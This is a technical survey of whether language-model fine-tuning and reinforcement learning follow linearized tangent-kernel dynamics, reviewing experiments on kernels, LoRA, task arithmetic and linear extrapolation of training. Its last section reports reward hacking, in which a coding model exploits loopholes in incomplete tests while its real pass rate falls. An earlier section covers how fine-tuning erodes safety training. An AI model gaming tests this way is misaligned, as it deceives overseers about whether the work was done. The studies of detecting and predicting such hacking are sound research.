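In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns to reproduce chosen answers. A linear account is more likely to fit this than any other kind of training a language model goes through. The model already has useful features, so its tangent kernel reflects them from the first step. The weights usually move little, because fine-tuning is short and uses a small learning rate. The model's starting outputs also tend to be close to the targets. Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training, κ, is proportional to that distance, so a small distance favours lazy training.

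Early support for this idea came from image models. In *More Than a Toy* (2022), Wei, Hu and Steinhardt ran kernel regression with the empirical tangent kernels of pretrained networks. On several image-recognition tasks, kernel regression came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning. That result prompted the first detailed study of the idea in language models.

### Kernel behaviour in a small language model

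Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why a model with more than 100 million weights can learn a task from a few dozen examples without overfitting. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

- *Linearization*: each step changes the output by about the current gradient times the movement of the weights.
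- *Fixed features*: the gradient stays about the same as it was before fine-tuning.

The step-by-step account needs only the first condition, while a fixed-kernel prediction needs both.

Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning meets both conditions in the infinite-width limit if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if the slope of the loss with respect to the output, measured before fine-tuning, goes to zero as the model widens. An infinitely wide model would then solve the task without further training.

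Whether a task is natural depends on the prompt. To classify a film review, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". This turns the task into the fill-in-the-blank problem that the model was pretrained on. The usual alternative is to attach a new output layer. If that layer starts with random weights, the starting error does not vanish, however wide the model is.

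There is little evidence for the width assumption. Malladi and colleagues compared two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks. The average slope fell clearly on one set of film reviews, from 0.32 to 0.25, but it hardly changed on most of the nine tasks they checked and rose slightly on three. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

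The main experiments used the smaller RoBERTa, with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and plain SGD:

| Task | Fine-tuning, prompt | Kernel, prompt | Fine-tuning, no prompt | Kernel, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
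| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 77.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

With a prompt, the kernel almost matches fine-tuning on the two sentiment tasks, but without one it trails by 5 to 12 points on all five tasks. The kernel's accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. When Malladi and colleagues removed the words "It was" from the SST-2 prompt and left only the blank, using 16 examples per label, fine-tuning lost about one point of accuracy and the kernel lost ten.

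Malladi and colleagues counted 12 of the 14 tasks as ones where the kernel consistently came close to fine-tuning. They used validation examples to choose the kernel method's regularization and the scale of its labels, which helped it somewhat. Because similar accuracy does not show that a kernel describes a network, they also tested the two conditions directly.

To test linearization, they put the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights and measured its accuracy. On SST-2, the pretrained model scored 79.0 per cent, the expansion 88.6 and the network fine-tuned with Adam 89.3, so the expansion recovered 93 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning. On SNLI, the pretrained model scored 49.8 per cent, the expansion 56.9 and the fine-tuned network 76.9, so the expansion recovered only 26 per cent.

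Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, but the thresholds used to count them are loose. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The linearization condition required the expansion to recover half of the improvement. The fixed-features condition allowed the kernel's entries to change by up to 200 per cent on average. On SST-2, one of the clearest successes, they changed by 66 per cent with 64 examples per label. A forecast based on the starting kernel could therefore be right about the final accuracy on such a task but wrong about the course of training.

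TREC, SNLI, QNLI, MPQA (the polarity of short phrases) and MNLI (another test of implication) consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, and the label word "Maybe" makes the SNLI and MNLI prompts ungrammatical. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the kernel did poorly on SNLI and MNLI, where the pretrained model did much better than chance, and fairly well on QNLI, where the pretrained model was close to chance.

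Training settings also affect how close fine-tuning is to linear. In sorting news by topic, the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task linearly, but that the best-performing rate was larger and made training more complicated. A developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore leave the lazy regime without noticing.

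More data widened the gap on some tasks. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, fine-tuning beat the kernel by 0.5 points with 16 examples per label, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. On TREC the gap narrowed from 24 points to 9, which is still large. These datasets are tiny by current fine-tuning standards, so the study covers the conditions most favourable to a linear account.

### A kernel for Adam

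The tangent kernel describes plain gradient descent, but most developers fine-tune with Adam or a variant. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Early in training with a small learning rate η, the gradient has barely changed, so this division leaves little more than the sign of each entry. Every weight then moves up or down by about η.

Malladi and colleagues derive the kernel for this sign-based training:

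K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x′; θ₀))

Here x′ is the training example and x is the input whose output changes. The sign-based kernel, unlike the ordinary one, is not symmetric. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradient (3, −1) at x and (0.1, 2) at x′. The ordinary kernel value is 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so gradient descent that raises the output at x′ lowers it at x. Under the sign-based kernel, a step that raises the output at x′ increases both weights equally, which raises the output at x by 3 − 1 = 2 units. A step that raises the output at x changes the output at x′ by 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 units. The choice of optimizer can therefore reverse the predicted effect of one example on another.

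The formula also uses only the sign of the error, not its size. Under sign-based training, updates therefore shrink only if the learning rate does, whereas under gradient descent they shrink as the model approaches its targets.

In the experiments, fine-tuning with signs alone performed about as well as Adam, which supports the approximation. But the approximation applies only to early training. In concurrent work, Littwin and Yang (2023) find that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

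The kernel account also extends to LoRA. One of LoRA's two small matrices starts at random and the other at zero, so the gradient for the zero matrix is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products, and the kernel consists of inner products between gradients. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA of sufficient rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, provided that full fine-tuning with SGD shows kernel behaviour.

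### Does linearization explain fine-tuning?

Malladi and colleagues found that some tasks are nearly linear and others are not. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, instead change the training so that it stays closer to linear. They add a penalty to the loss,

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. They apply it only when the downhill direction of the original loss also points back towards those values, so that the penalty does not work against the fit.

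For squared loss and a penalty of strength λ applied throughout training, the distance the weights travel by time t is provably at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. Without the penalty, this last factor is t. At time 10, a penalty of λ = 5 lowers the factor from 10 to 0.2.

A second bound limits the gap between the outputs of the penalized network and the linear model. This bound grows roughly in proportion to training time, however strong the penalty, partly because the linear model in the proof is trained without a penalty. A very strong penalty would hold the network at its starting point while the linear model went on to fit the data.

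The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune the 125-million-weight RoBERTa. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2 is the same film-review task as before. "Divergence" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and the linear model's, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: divergence | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: divergence | SST-2: accuracy |
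|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.210 | 79.7 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.196 | 80.2 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.200 | 80.4 | 0.369 | 0.476 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.138 | 79.6 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 0.106 | 74.6 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

The divergence falls unevenly as the penalty increases, dropping by about half on CoLA and by 41 per cent on SST-2 between no penalty and the strongest one. The strongest penalty also lowers accuracy by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2. The divergence at the penalties with the best accuracy is about as large as with no penalty.

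The remaining divergence is not small. Ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 has a divergence of about 0.54, the same as between a model that gives a review a 95 per cent chance of being positive and one that gives it 47.5 per cent. The SST-2 results also weaken the argument that small weight changes must make fine-tuning nearly linear. The strongest penalty cut the distance the weights moved to less than an eighth, but more than half of the divergence remained.

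The title therefore claims more than the results support. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues state in an appendix that their analysis of linearity covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. They believe ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes contain a similar pull towards the starting weights, but they leave that for future work. They also tested only small models, with about 125 million weights each.

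### Predicting difficulty from the kernel

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to forecast how well fine-tuning would go from the kernel's condition number. This is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, with 0.0001 added to both because the smallest is almost always near zero. They computed the kernel on 32 training examples before fine-tuning. For Yelp, a large set of business reviews, this took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

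The condition number predicted the ranking of tasks by accuracy fairly well. With the same parts of three layers fine-tuned on each dataset, it was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp and 9.6 for IMDb. Accuracy rose as the condition number fell, from 73.3 per cent on CoLA to 83.6 on SST-2, 88.2 on Yelp and 89.5 on IMDb. Other choices of layers gave similar rankings, sometimes with two datasets swapped, as did the language models GPT-2 and OPT-125M. Each comparison included only three or four datasets, so these rankings are weak evidence.

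The condition number was much less useful for choosing which layers to fine-tune. On IMDb, it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 across four choices of layers and weight matrices, while accuracy varied by only 0.07 points. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that different choices change the model's effective complexity, which their fixed constant of 0.0001 does not reflect. A related measure that compares largest eigenvalues worked better, and usually followed the training loss when they added layers.

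Their theory does not fully explain the ranking of tasks. It bounds the training loss from above using the smallest eigenvalue and from below using the largest. When the smallest eigenvalue is near zero, the upper bound is about the loss of a model that always outputs zero. A larger top eigenvalue only lowers the lower bound, so neither bound is a reason to expect a high loss when the condition number is high.

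The condition number also does not depend on the labels, because the kernel depends only on the model and the inputs. It would be the same whether a model was fine-tuned to call good films good or to call them bad. At best, the condition number can be used to predict the loss, but not which of the two behaviours the model will learn.

### Kernels that change size but not direction

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernel while fine-tuning two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. Each model has about 8 billion weights. They treated the kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine of the angle between the lists from before and after training. A cosine of 1 means that the kernel has changed only in overall size.

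The kernel's size changed, but the cosine stayed above 0.99 in most cases over ten passes through the data. It was at least 0.985 with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and in one model it stayed above 0.99 for 50 passes. Raising the learning rate to ten times its usual value made little difference, but raising it to a hundred times that value made training diverge.

If only the kernel's size changes, the fixed-kernel formula still gives the right path, but the network travels along it at a different speed. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a kernel that also turns slightly. With a cosine of at least 1 − ε, training matches a fixed kernel on a rescaled clock, apart from an error at each moment of at most

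√(2ε)/(1 − ε)

times the size of the starting kernel and the size of the loss gradient. For a cosine of 0.99, this fraction is 0.14, so a cosine that looks almost perfect still permits an error of up to 14 per cent on this scale. The errors can also accumulate over many steps.

The cosine can stay high while weak patterns change much more, because the largest eigenvalue dominates it. In handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a ratio of roughly 42 to 1 between the eigenvalues of the first two patterns. If a kernel has eigenvalues 42 and 1 and the second rises to 5, the network learns the second pattern five times as fast, but the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 0.996. If the second eigenvalue instead drops to zero, the network can no longer learn that pattern, yet the cosine is 0.9997. A high cosine is therefore good evidence about what the network learns fastest, but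 a rare behaviour that depends on a small eigenvalue could change a great deal with little effect on the cosine.

Wang and colleagues used the starting kernel to choose training data. They took 1,000 examples from each specialist field and added 9,000 general examples that had high average kernel values with the specialist ones. Fine-tuning on the combined data raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's average score across eight tests from 67.9 to 76.6, compared with 68.7 for the specialist examples alone. Much of this gain came from adding general data on similar topics. Selecting the general examples only by the similarity of the model's internal representations gave most of the benefit on three of the four tests compared. Scores were 0.4 to 2.2 points higher with kernel selection on those three tests and 6 points higher on the fourth, a test of reading contracts.

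### How one example changes other answers

The step-by-step account gives more detail about particular answers. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply to language models the three-factor decomposition that Ren's handwritten-digit experiments illustrated earlier. After one small step on a prompt x′ with the answer y′, the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens at another prompt x change by about

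−η · A(x) · K(x, x′) · G(x′, y′)

A is the adjustment that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and G is the push from the training example. In supervised fine-tuning, G equals the model's probabilities at x′ minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. For a whole answer, the change is a sum over token positions, and each position has its own kernel values with every position in the training answer.

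Suppose that there are only three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at both prompts, and that the kernel passes each token's push on to the same token. Training on the second token gives

G = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1)

so the scores of the first and third tokens fall and that of the second rises. After the adjustment A, the log-probabilities change in proportion to (−0.36, 1.14, 0.24). The third token becomes more likely even though its score fell, because the score of the most likely token fell much further. A step of fine-tuning can thus raise the probability of an answer that resembles nothing in the training data.

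Ren and Sutherland use the decomposition to explain a kind of hallucination. Fine-tuning on the answer to one question also makes that answer more likely as a reply to other questions, so a model may use phrases or facts from the wrong training example.

### A step-by-step theory of safety behaviour

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) extend this decomposition from single answers to a broad disposition. They define an alignment score as the probability that the model's answer to a random prompt belongs to a chosen set, such as safe answers. In practice, a second model judges which answers belong to the set. They then calculate how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the score.

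The calculation compares the model's next-token probabilities when the finished answer is aligned with those when it is not. A step raises the score if it moves the model towards the first set of probabilities and away from the second. The effect scales with the probability of an aligned answer times the probability of a non-aligned one, so it is greatest when the two are equally likely.

Because G is the model's own probabilities minus the target, the change splits into two parts. The training target produces the "driving force", which depends on whether the new data resemble aligned or non-aligned answers. The model's own probabilities produce the "rebound force", which pushes against the model's current tendency.

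In the simplest case, where each token affects only itself, the rebound force is

−p⁺ Σ(π⁺)² + p⁻ Σ(π⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned answer, and π⁺ and π⁻ are the next-token probabilities for each. Each sum of squares is large when the probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose 90 per cent of answers are aligned and the non-aligned ones begin with any of four equally likely tokens. If every aligned answer begins with the same token, such as the first word of a stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875. If the aligned answers also begin with any of four equally likely tokens, the force is only −0.2.

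The theory therefore predicts that later fine-tuning will undo safety training more easily if that training taught a narrow range of answers. It also predicts that a model which has lost its safety training will relearn it faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training has changed the probabilities within the aligned and non-aligned answers. Huang and colleagues report both reversal and faster relearning in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment. Their safety experiments were also consistent with the predicted effect of a narrow range of answers.

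These predictions rest on the assumption, shared by Ren, that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly stable. Huang and colleagues cite evidence for it from full fine-tuning of base models over a limited number of steps. Wang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with it but, for the reason given above, do not rule out changes in weak patterns.

Like Ren's account of single examples, the theory describes one small step at a time. It can explain why a disposition weakens or returns. It also predicts the direction and relative speed of some changes, but not the final alignment score.

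### Pretraining can set the regime

The results so far treat the pretrained model as given. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that the initial random weights before pretraining can determine whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich. They study the diagonal linear network from earlier, which has separate first-layer and second-layer weights for each input feature. After pretraining, they keep the first layer, reset the second layer's weights to a chosen size and rebalance the network so that its output is zero when fine-tuning starts.

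This network finds the solution that fits the fine-tuning data with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on each feature's coefficient depends on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues derive an exact formula for the penalty, which includes the relative size of the two layers at the start of pretraining. On their scale, this is 0 when the layers are equal in size and approaches −1 when the second layer is much larger.

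The table below applies their formula to a network with small starting weights, a pretrained coefficient of about 3.2 and a second layer reset to zero:

| Relative size of the layers | Cost of a coefficient of 1 on a pretrained feature | Cost of a coefficient of 1 on a new feature | Increase in cost when the pretrained feature's coefficient doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 2.95 | 3.9 times |
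| −0.99 | 1.59 | 5.26 | 2.4 times |

In the first row, the penalty for using a new feature is about 38 times the penalty for reusing a pretrained one, and the penalty grows almost as the square of the coefficient, as in lazy training. In the second row, the ratio is only about three, and the penalty is closer to proportional to the coefficient, as in rich training, which favours solutions that use few features. In the second case, fine-tuning can select and refine pretrained features rather than reuse them all unchanged.

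If pretraining has enough data to recover its target exactly, the two networks end up computing the same function, but they would still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Testing a pretrained model's behaviour therefore cannot establish how linear its fine-tuning will be, although measuring its kernel and how the kernel changes with the weights might.

The theory identifies four regimes. In two of them, one lazy and one rich, fine-tuning does not depend on pretraining. In the third, fine-tuning is lazy and relies heavily on pretrained features. The fourth balances reliance on pretrained features against a preference for few features, because no setting maximizes both. Larger starting weights in pretraining, or a larger reset of the second layer, push fine-tuning towards the lazy regime that does not depend on pretraining.

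Anguita and colleagues tested these ideas on a ResNet pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others, repeating the experiment for 50 random choices of classes. Smaller starting weights in the early layers and a smaller overall scale both improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the order of neighbouring settings was not always consistent. In the last layer, fine-tuning compressed the representation into fewer dimensions but kept it aligned with the pretrained one, which is consistent with the compromise regime. Their transformer experiments used modular addition rather than language.

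These results are compatible with the high cosines in 8-billion-weight models, since a particular pretraining recipe may produce lazy fine-tuning. But they mean that fine-tuning may be nearly linear in one family of models and not in another with different starting weights.

### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

A developer can also make fine-tuning exactly linear by training the network's first-order expansion instead of the network. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) compares the two procedures. Task arithmetic means fine-tuning a model separately on several tasks and adding the resulting weight changes together, in the hope that the combined model can do all of them.

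If fine-tuning were linear, the effects of two weight changes τ₁ and τ₂ would simply add:

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ₂

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, relies on nonlinear effects. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fine-tuned the models normally and put the resulting weight changes into the linear expansion, much as Malladi and colleagues had done. The expansion performed clearly worse than the fine-tuned networks. Task arithmetic often works on ordinary networks, but that doesn't establish that their fine-tuning is close to linear.

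Task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from fine-tuning on separate tasks, also needs more than linearity. Even if the effects of two weight changes on the outputs add exactly, the combined model does well on the first task only if the second change has little effect on the outputs for that task's inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement and find that it arises in pretraining.

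Training the linear expansion directly reduced interference between the weight changes from different tasks, and the combined models did better than those from ordinary fine-tuning. On a single task, however, ordinary fine-tuning usually did better. The improvement was in combining tasks, although Rahimi Afzal and colleagues summarize the result more broadly, as linearized models outperforming nonlinear ones in fine-tuning. The linear theory exactly describes a model trained this way, but a forecast for that model may be wrong for the same network after ordinary fine-tuning.

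## Is reinforcement learning of language models close to linear?

During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model's weights and outputs often change at a nearly steady rate, so a developer can use one stretch of training to forecast the next. But this regularity is not the same as lazy training. Some skills and ways of cheating the reward still appear suddenly.

### Training on the model's own answers

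Supervised fine-tuning trains on a fixed set of correct answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, so each update changes the data for the next one. This can make progress very uneven even if the network is exactly linear in its weights.

Take a model with a single weight s, the log-odds of the correct answer, so that the probability of that answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Supervised fine-tuning raises s at a rate of 1 − p, which is greatest when the model is wrong. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises s at an average rate of p(1 − p), because the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With large groups, this changes the rate to √(p(1 − p)). Starting from p =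 0.1 per cent, the times needed are:

| Training | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 905 | 1,013 | 1,026 |
| Reinforcement learning, GRPO scaling | 43 | 63 | 68 |

In the second row, the model stays below 1 per cent accuracy for 88 per cent of the time and then improves abruptly, although the tangent kernel never changes. Small groups slow the start further. At p = 0.1 per cent, about 98 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer, so they provide no gradient under GRPO. One could still calculate the time of the jump from the kernel and the starting probability, but not by extrapolating the early accuracy curve.

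### Straight paths in weights and outputs

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 13 training runs. They are a different team from the one that measured kernels during fine-tuning. Twelve runs used RLVR, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and with various datasets, algorithms and learning rates, and one used supervised training for comparison. The team fitted a straight line to each weight's values during training and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

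The median R² for the weights was between 0.73 and 0.87 in the RLVR runs and 0.43 in the supervised run. A weight that wandered at random with no overall drift would have an average R² of about 0.44, so the RLVR runs show a steady drift, while the supervised run shows little sign of one. The training method may not explain all of this difference, because the supervised run also used a different model and dataset and a learning rate at least 100 times as high.

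For the outputs, Wang and colleagues took solutions the starting model had written to competition problems and tracked the log-probability of each token. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84, compared with 0.34 in the supervised run. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely in one run, while many tokens in calculations hardly changed. In every run, however, more than a quarter of the tokens had an R² below 0.7. The test also covers only answers the model could write before training, so it could miss a new kind of answer.

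### Two meanings of "linear"

In these results, "linear" means that weights and outputs change linearly over time. This neither implies nor follows from the assumption in linearized training theory that outputs depend linearly on weights.

In the two-point example with labels (1, 1), the network is exactly linear in its weights, but its test output rises quickly and then levels off at 0.5. A straight line fitted to that output from time 0 to time 3 has an R² of only 0.52. If the weight in the network θ²x moves at constant speed from 1 to 2, as it would under the sign-based updates that approximate Adam, the weight's path is perfectly straight and the output's path has an R² of 0.99. But the kernel quadruples and the linear approximation fails in this case, as shown earlier.

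Straight paths therefore do not establish that RLVR is lazy. A direct test would put the trained weights into the first-order expansion, as Malladi and colleagues did for supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' closest evidence comes from a representative layer, which multiplies its weights by its input. Both the weights and the input change during training, but the product of the two changes contributed little to the layer's output. This is consistent with a nearly linear network but does not test the whole model.

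### What makes the paths straight?

Wang and colleagues tested three possible causes by changing one condition at a time:

- *Small updates.* Weights that changed by more than 5 per cent still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold harmed the model's accuracy but left the median at 0.84.
- *The Adam optimizer.* With plain SGD, the median was 0.81.
- *Earlier supervised fine-tuning.* A model trained by RLVR directly after pretraining had a median of 0.87.

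They attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards instead. RLVR usually gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalizes sound steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. These errors largely cancel over many answers, leaving a push towards patterns that occur often in successful answers, while rare patterns are lost in the noise.

To test this, Wang and colleagues added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58 when they reversed the sign token by token, and to 0.57 when they reversed it for whole sequences, which they also cut off at random points. Adding more noise eventually lowered R² again. Noise therefore seems to contribute, but these experiments did not reproduce the R² values seen in RLVR.

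They also prove that the average GRPO update stays close to a fixed direction, the average log-probability gradient of the starting model's correct answers. The proof assumes lazy training, so it cannot be evidence that RLVR is lazy. It also doesn't support the explanation from noise, because it concerns the average update, which has no sampling noise. Its error bound gets looser as the gradients of correct answers become more varied. Under the theorem, the speed of training still depends on the current success rate, so training can follow a straight path at an uneven speed.

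### How far ahead can a straight line predict?

The simplest forecast extends a straight line through two saved checkpoints. When Wang and colleagues used steps 0 and 300, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked when they extended the line to about step 900 and declined beyond that. Any error in the measured change between the checkpoints grows with the distance of the forecast, so it triples by step 900 and would be ten times as large by step 3,000.

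Their reported 6.1-fold speed-up depends on correcting this error regularly. They alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps, re-estimating the direction nine times, and passed 38 per cent accuracy after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 in ordinary training. For a target of 40 per cent, alternating 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated steps gave only a 1.6-fold speed-up. These results are good evidence for short forecasts, but they did not predict the whole run from its beginning.

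Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the token scores directly, without changing the weights. This gave an average accuracy of 46.7 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8 per cent for the model from real training. They suggest that extrapolation avoids damage that occurs late in training. The higher accuracy makes the method useful, but it also means that the extrapolation did not correctly predict the result of real training.

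Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, extrapolated along a single direction for each weight matrix, the one that accounts for most of its movement so far. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier used a similar idea to speed up training by up to 2.5 times. Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps and compared forecasts made from the first 50 or 125. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, in per cent:

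| Model size | Before training | Real training, step 500 | From 50 steps: step 500 | From 50 steps: step 1,000 | From 125 steps: step 500 | From 125 steps: step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| 4 billion | 64.0 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| 8 billion | 73.9 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 22.7 | 87.5 | 85.6 |

All the forecasts for step 500 come within 4 points of real training, but two of those for step 1,000 are worse than the untrained model. Basing the forecast on more of the run makes it much better for the 8-billion-weight model but worse for the 4-billion-weight one, so a developer would not know in advance how far to trust a linear forecast.

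Wei and colleagues report that movement along the main direction fits a straight line with an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices. This is weaker evidence of a real trend than it looks, because a very large number of weights moving at random with no drift would still give an R² of about 0.96. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is better evidence, because extending a random movement would not make a model better at mathematics.

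Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, ran a stricter test. They fitted lines to the first 10 checkpoints of RLVR runs on four models and used the lines to predict the main component of each weight change at the next five. For more than half of the weight changes, R² was below zero, meaning that the line predicted the values less accurately than their average would have. The studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because a line fitted to a whole run can capture a slow trend even if noise outweighs that trend over a few checkpoints. But a high R² over a completed run does not guarantee good forecasts for individual weights.

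### A kernel account of falling diversity

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the step-by-step account to reinforcement learning. The formula resembles Ren and Sutherland's for supervised fine-tuning, except that the reward for the whole answer multiplies each token's contribution, and the total is averaged over answers the model itself generates.

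Tomihari splits the empirical tangent kernel into a part that depends on how similar the model's final internal representations are at two points in a text, and a part that depends on how training changes those representations. In the two models examined, the representations were fairly similar even for unrelated texts, with average cosines of 0.61 and 0.66. When the similarity is positive, the first part of the kernel causes an update to a token in one context to move the same token in the same direction in other contexts. Rewarding a word in one answer therefore makes it more likely elsewhere too. Tomihari argues that because a model mostly samples words to which it already assigns high probability, training makes it more confident and its answers less diverse.

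This argument also requires that the likelier token tends to earn more reward, since otherwise it does not gain on average. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and always earn the same reward. Sampling the first token raises its score by 0.3, and sampling the second lowers the first token's score by 0.7. These effects cancel on average because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7, although chance differences between samples can still favour the likelier token in a particular run.

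In an experiment with the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, diversity fell throughout training, as the account predicts. The rewards came from another model rather than an automatic check, so this was not RLVR. The analysis explains why diversity falls but does not predict how much will remain.

### Sudden skills and sudden cheating

Some abilities appear abruptly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-weight model to write programs for a puzzle game in an invented language. At first, the model solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward alone, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of tests each program passed and then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model fully solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems. Its success rate then jumped to nearly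 100 per cent.

Extrapolating linearly from the early success rates would not have predicted this jump. But the weights could still have moved along a straight path, and the network could even be linear, since the one-weight model above behaves in much the same way.

The mix of training problems can determine whether progress is smooth. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns to chain operations it can already perform. If the problems get longer gradually, mastering one length makes the next learnable, and progress is steady. Large gaps in length produce long plateaus followed by jumps. The same pattern appeared in language models trained on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits.

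Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, can reverse an earlier trend in performance. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-weight coding model using an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. Its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49 per cent by about step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 per cent. Most of the hacking emerged in the last 60 steps. A forecast based on the first 100 steps would have been wrong about the direction in which the pass rate on the complete tests then moved.

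Beigi and colleagues found an earlier warning sign by asking saved checkpoints whether a given program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit them. Checkpoints that showed more understanding of the loopholes tended to hack more later, even if they rarely hacked at the time.

The timing can sometimes be predicted before a run begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit a loophole. In 325 runs, the onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt, as well as the initial rate of hacking. The paper's simulator stores the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack for every training problem. It samples answers from these odds and updates them by a linear rule, much as in the one-weight example, except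 that an answer to one problem can also affect the odds for others.

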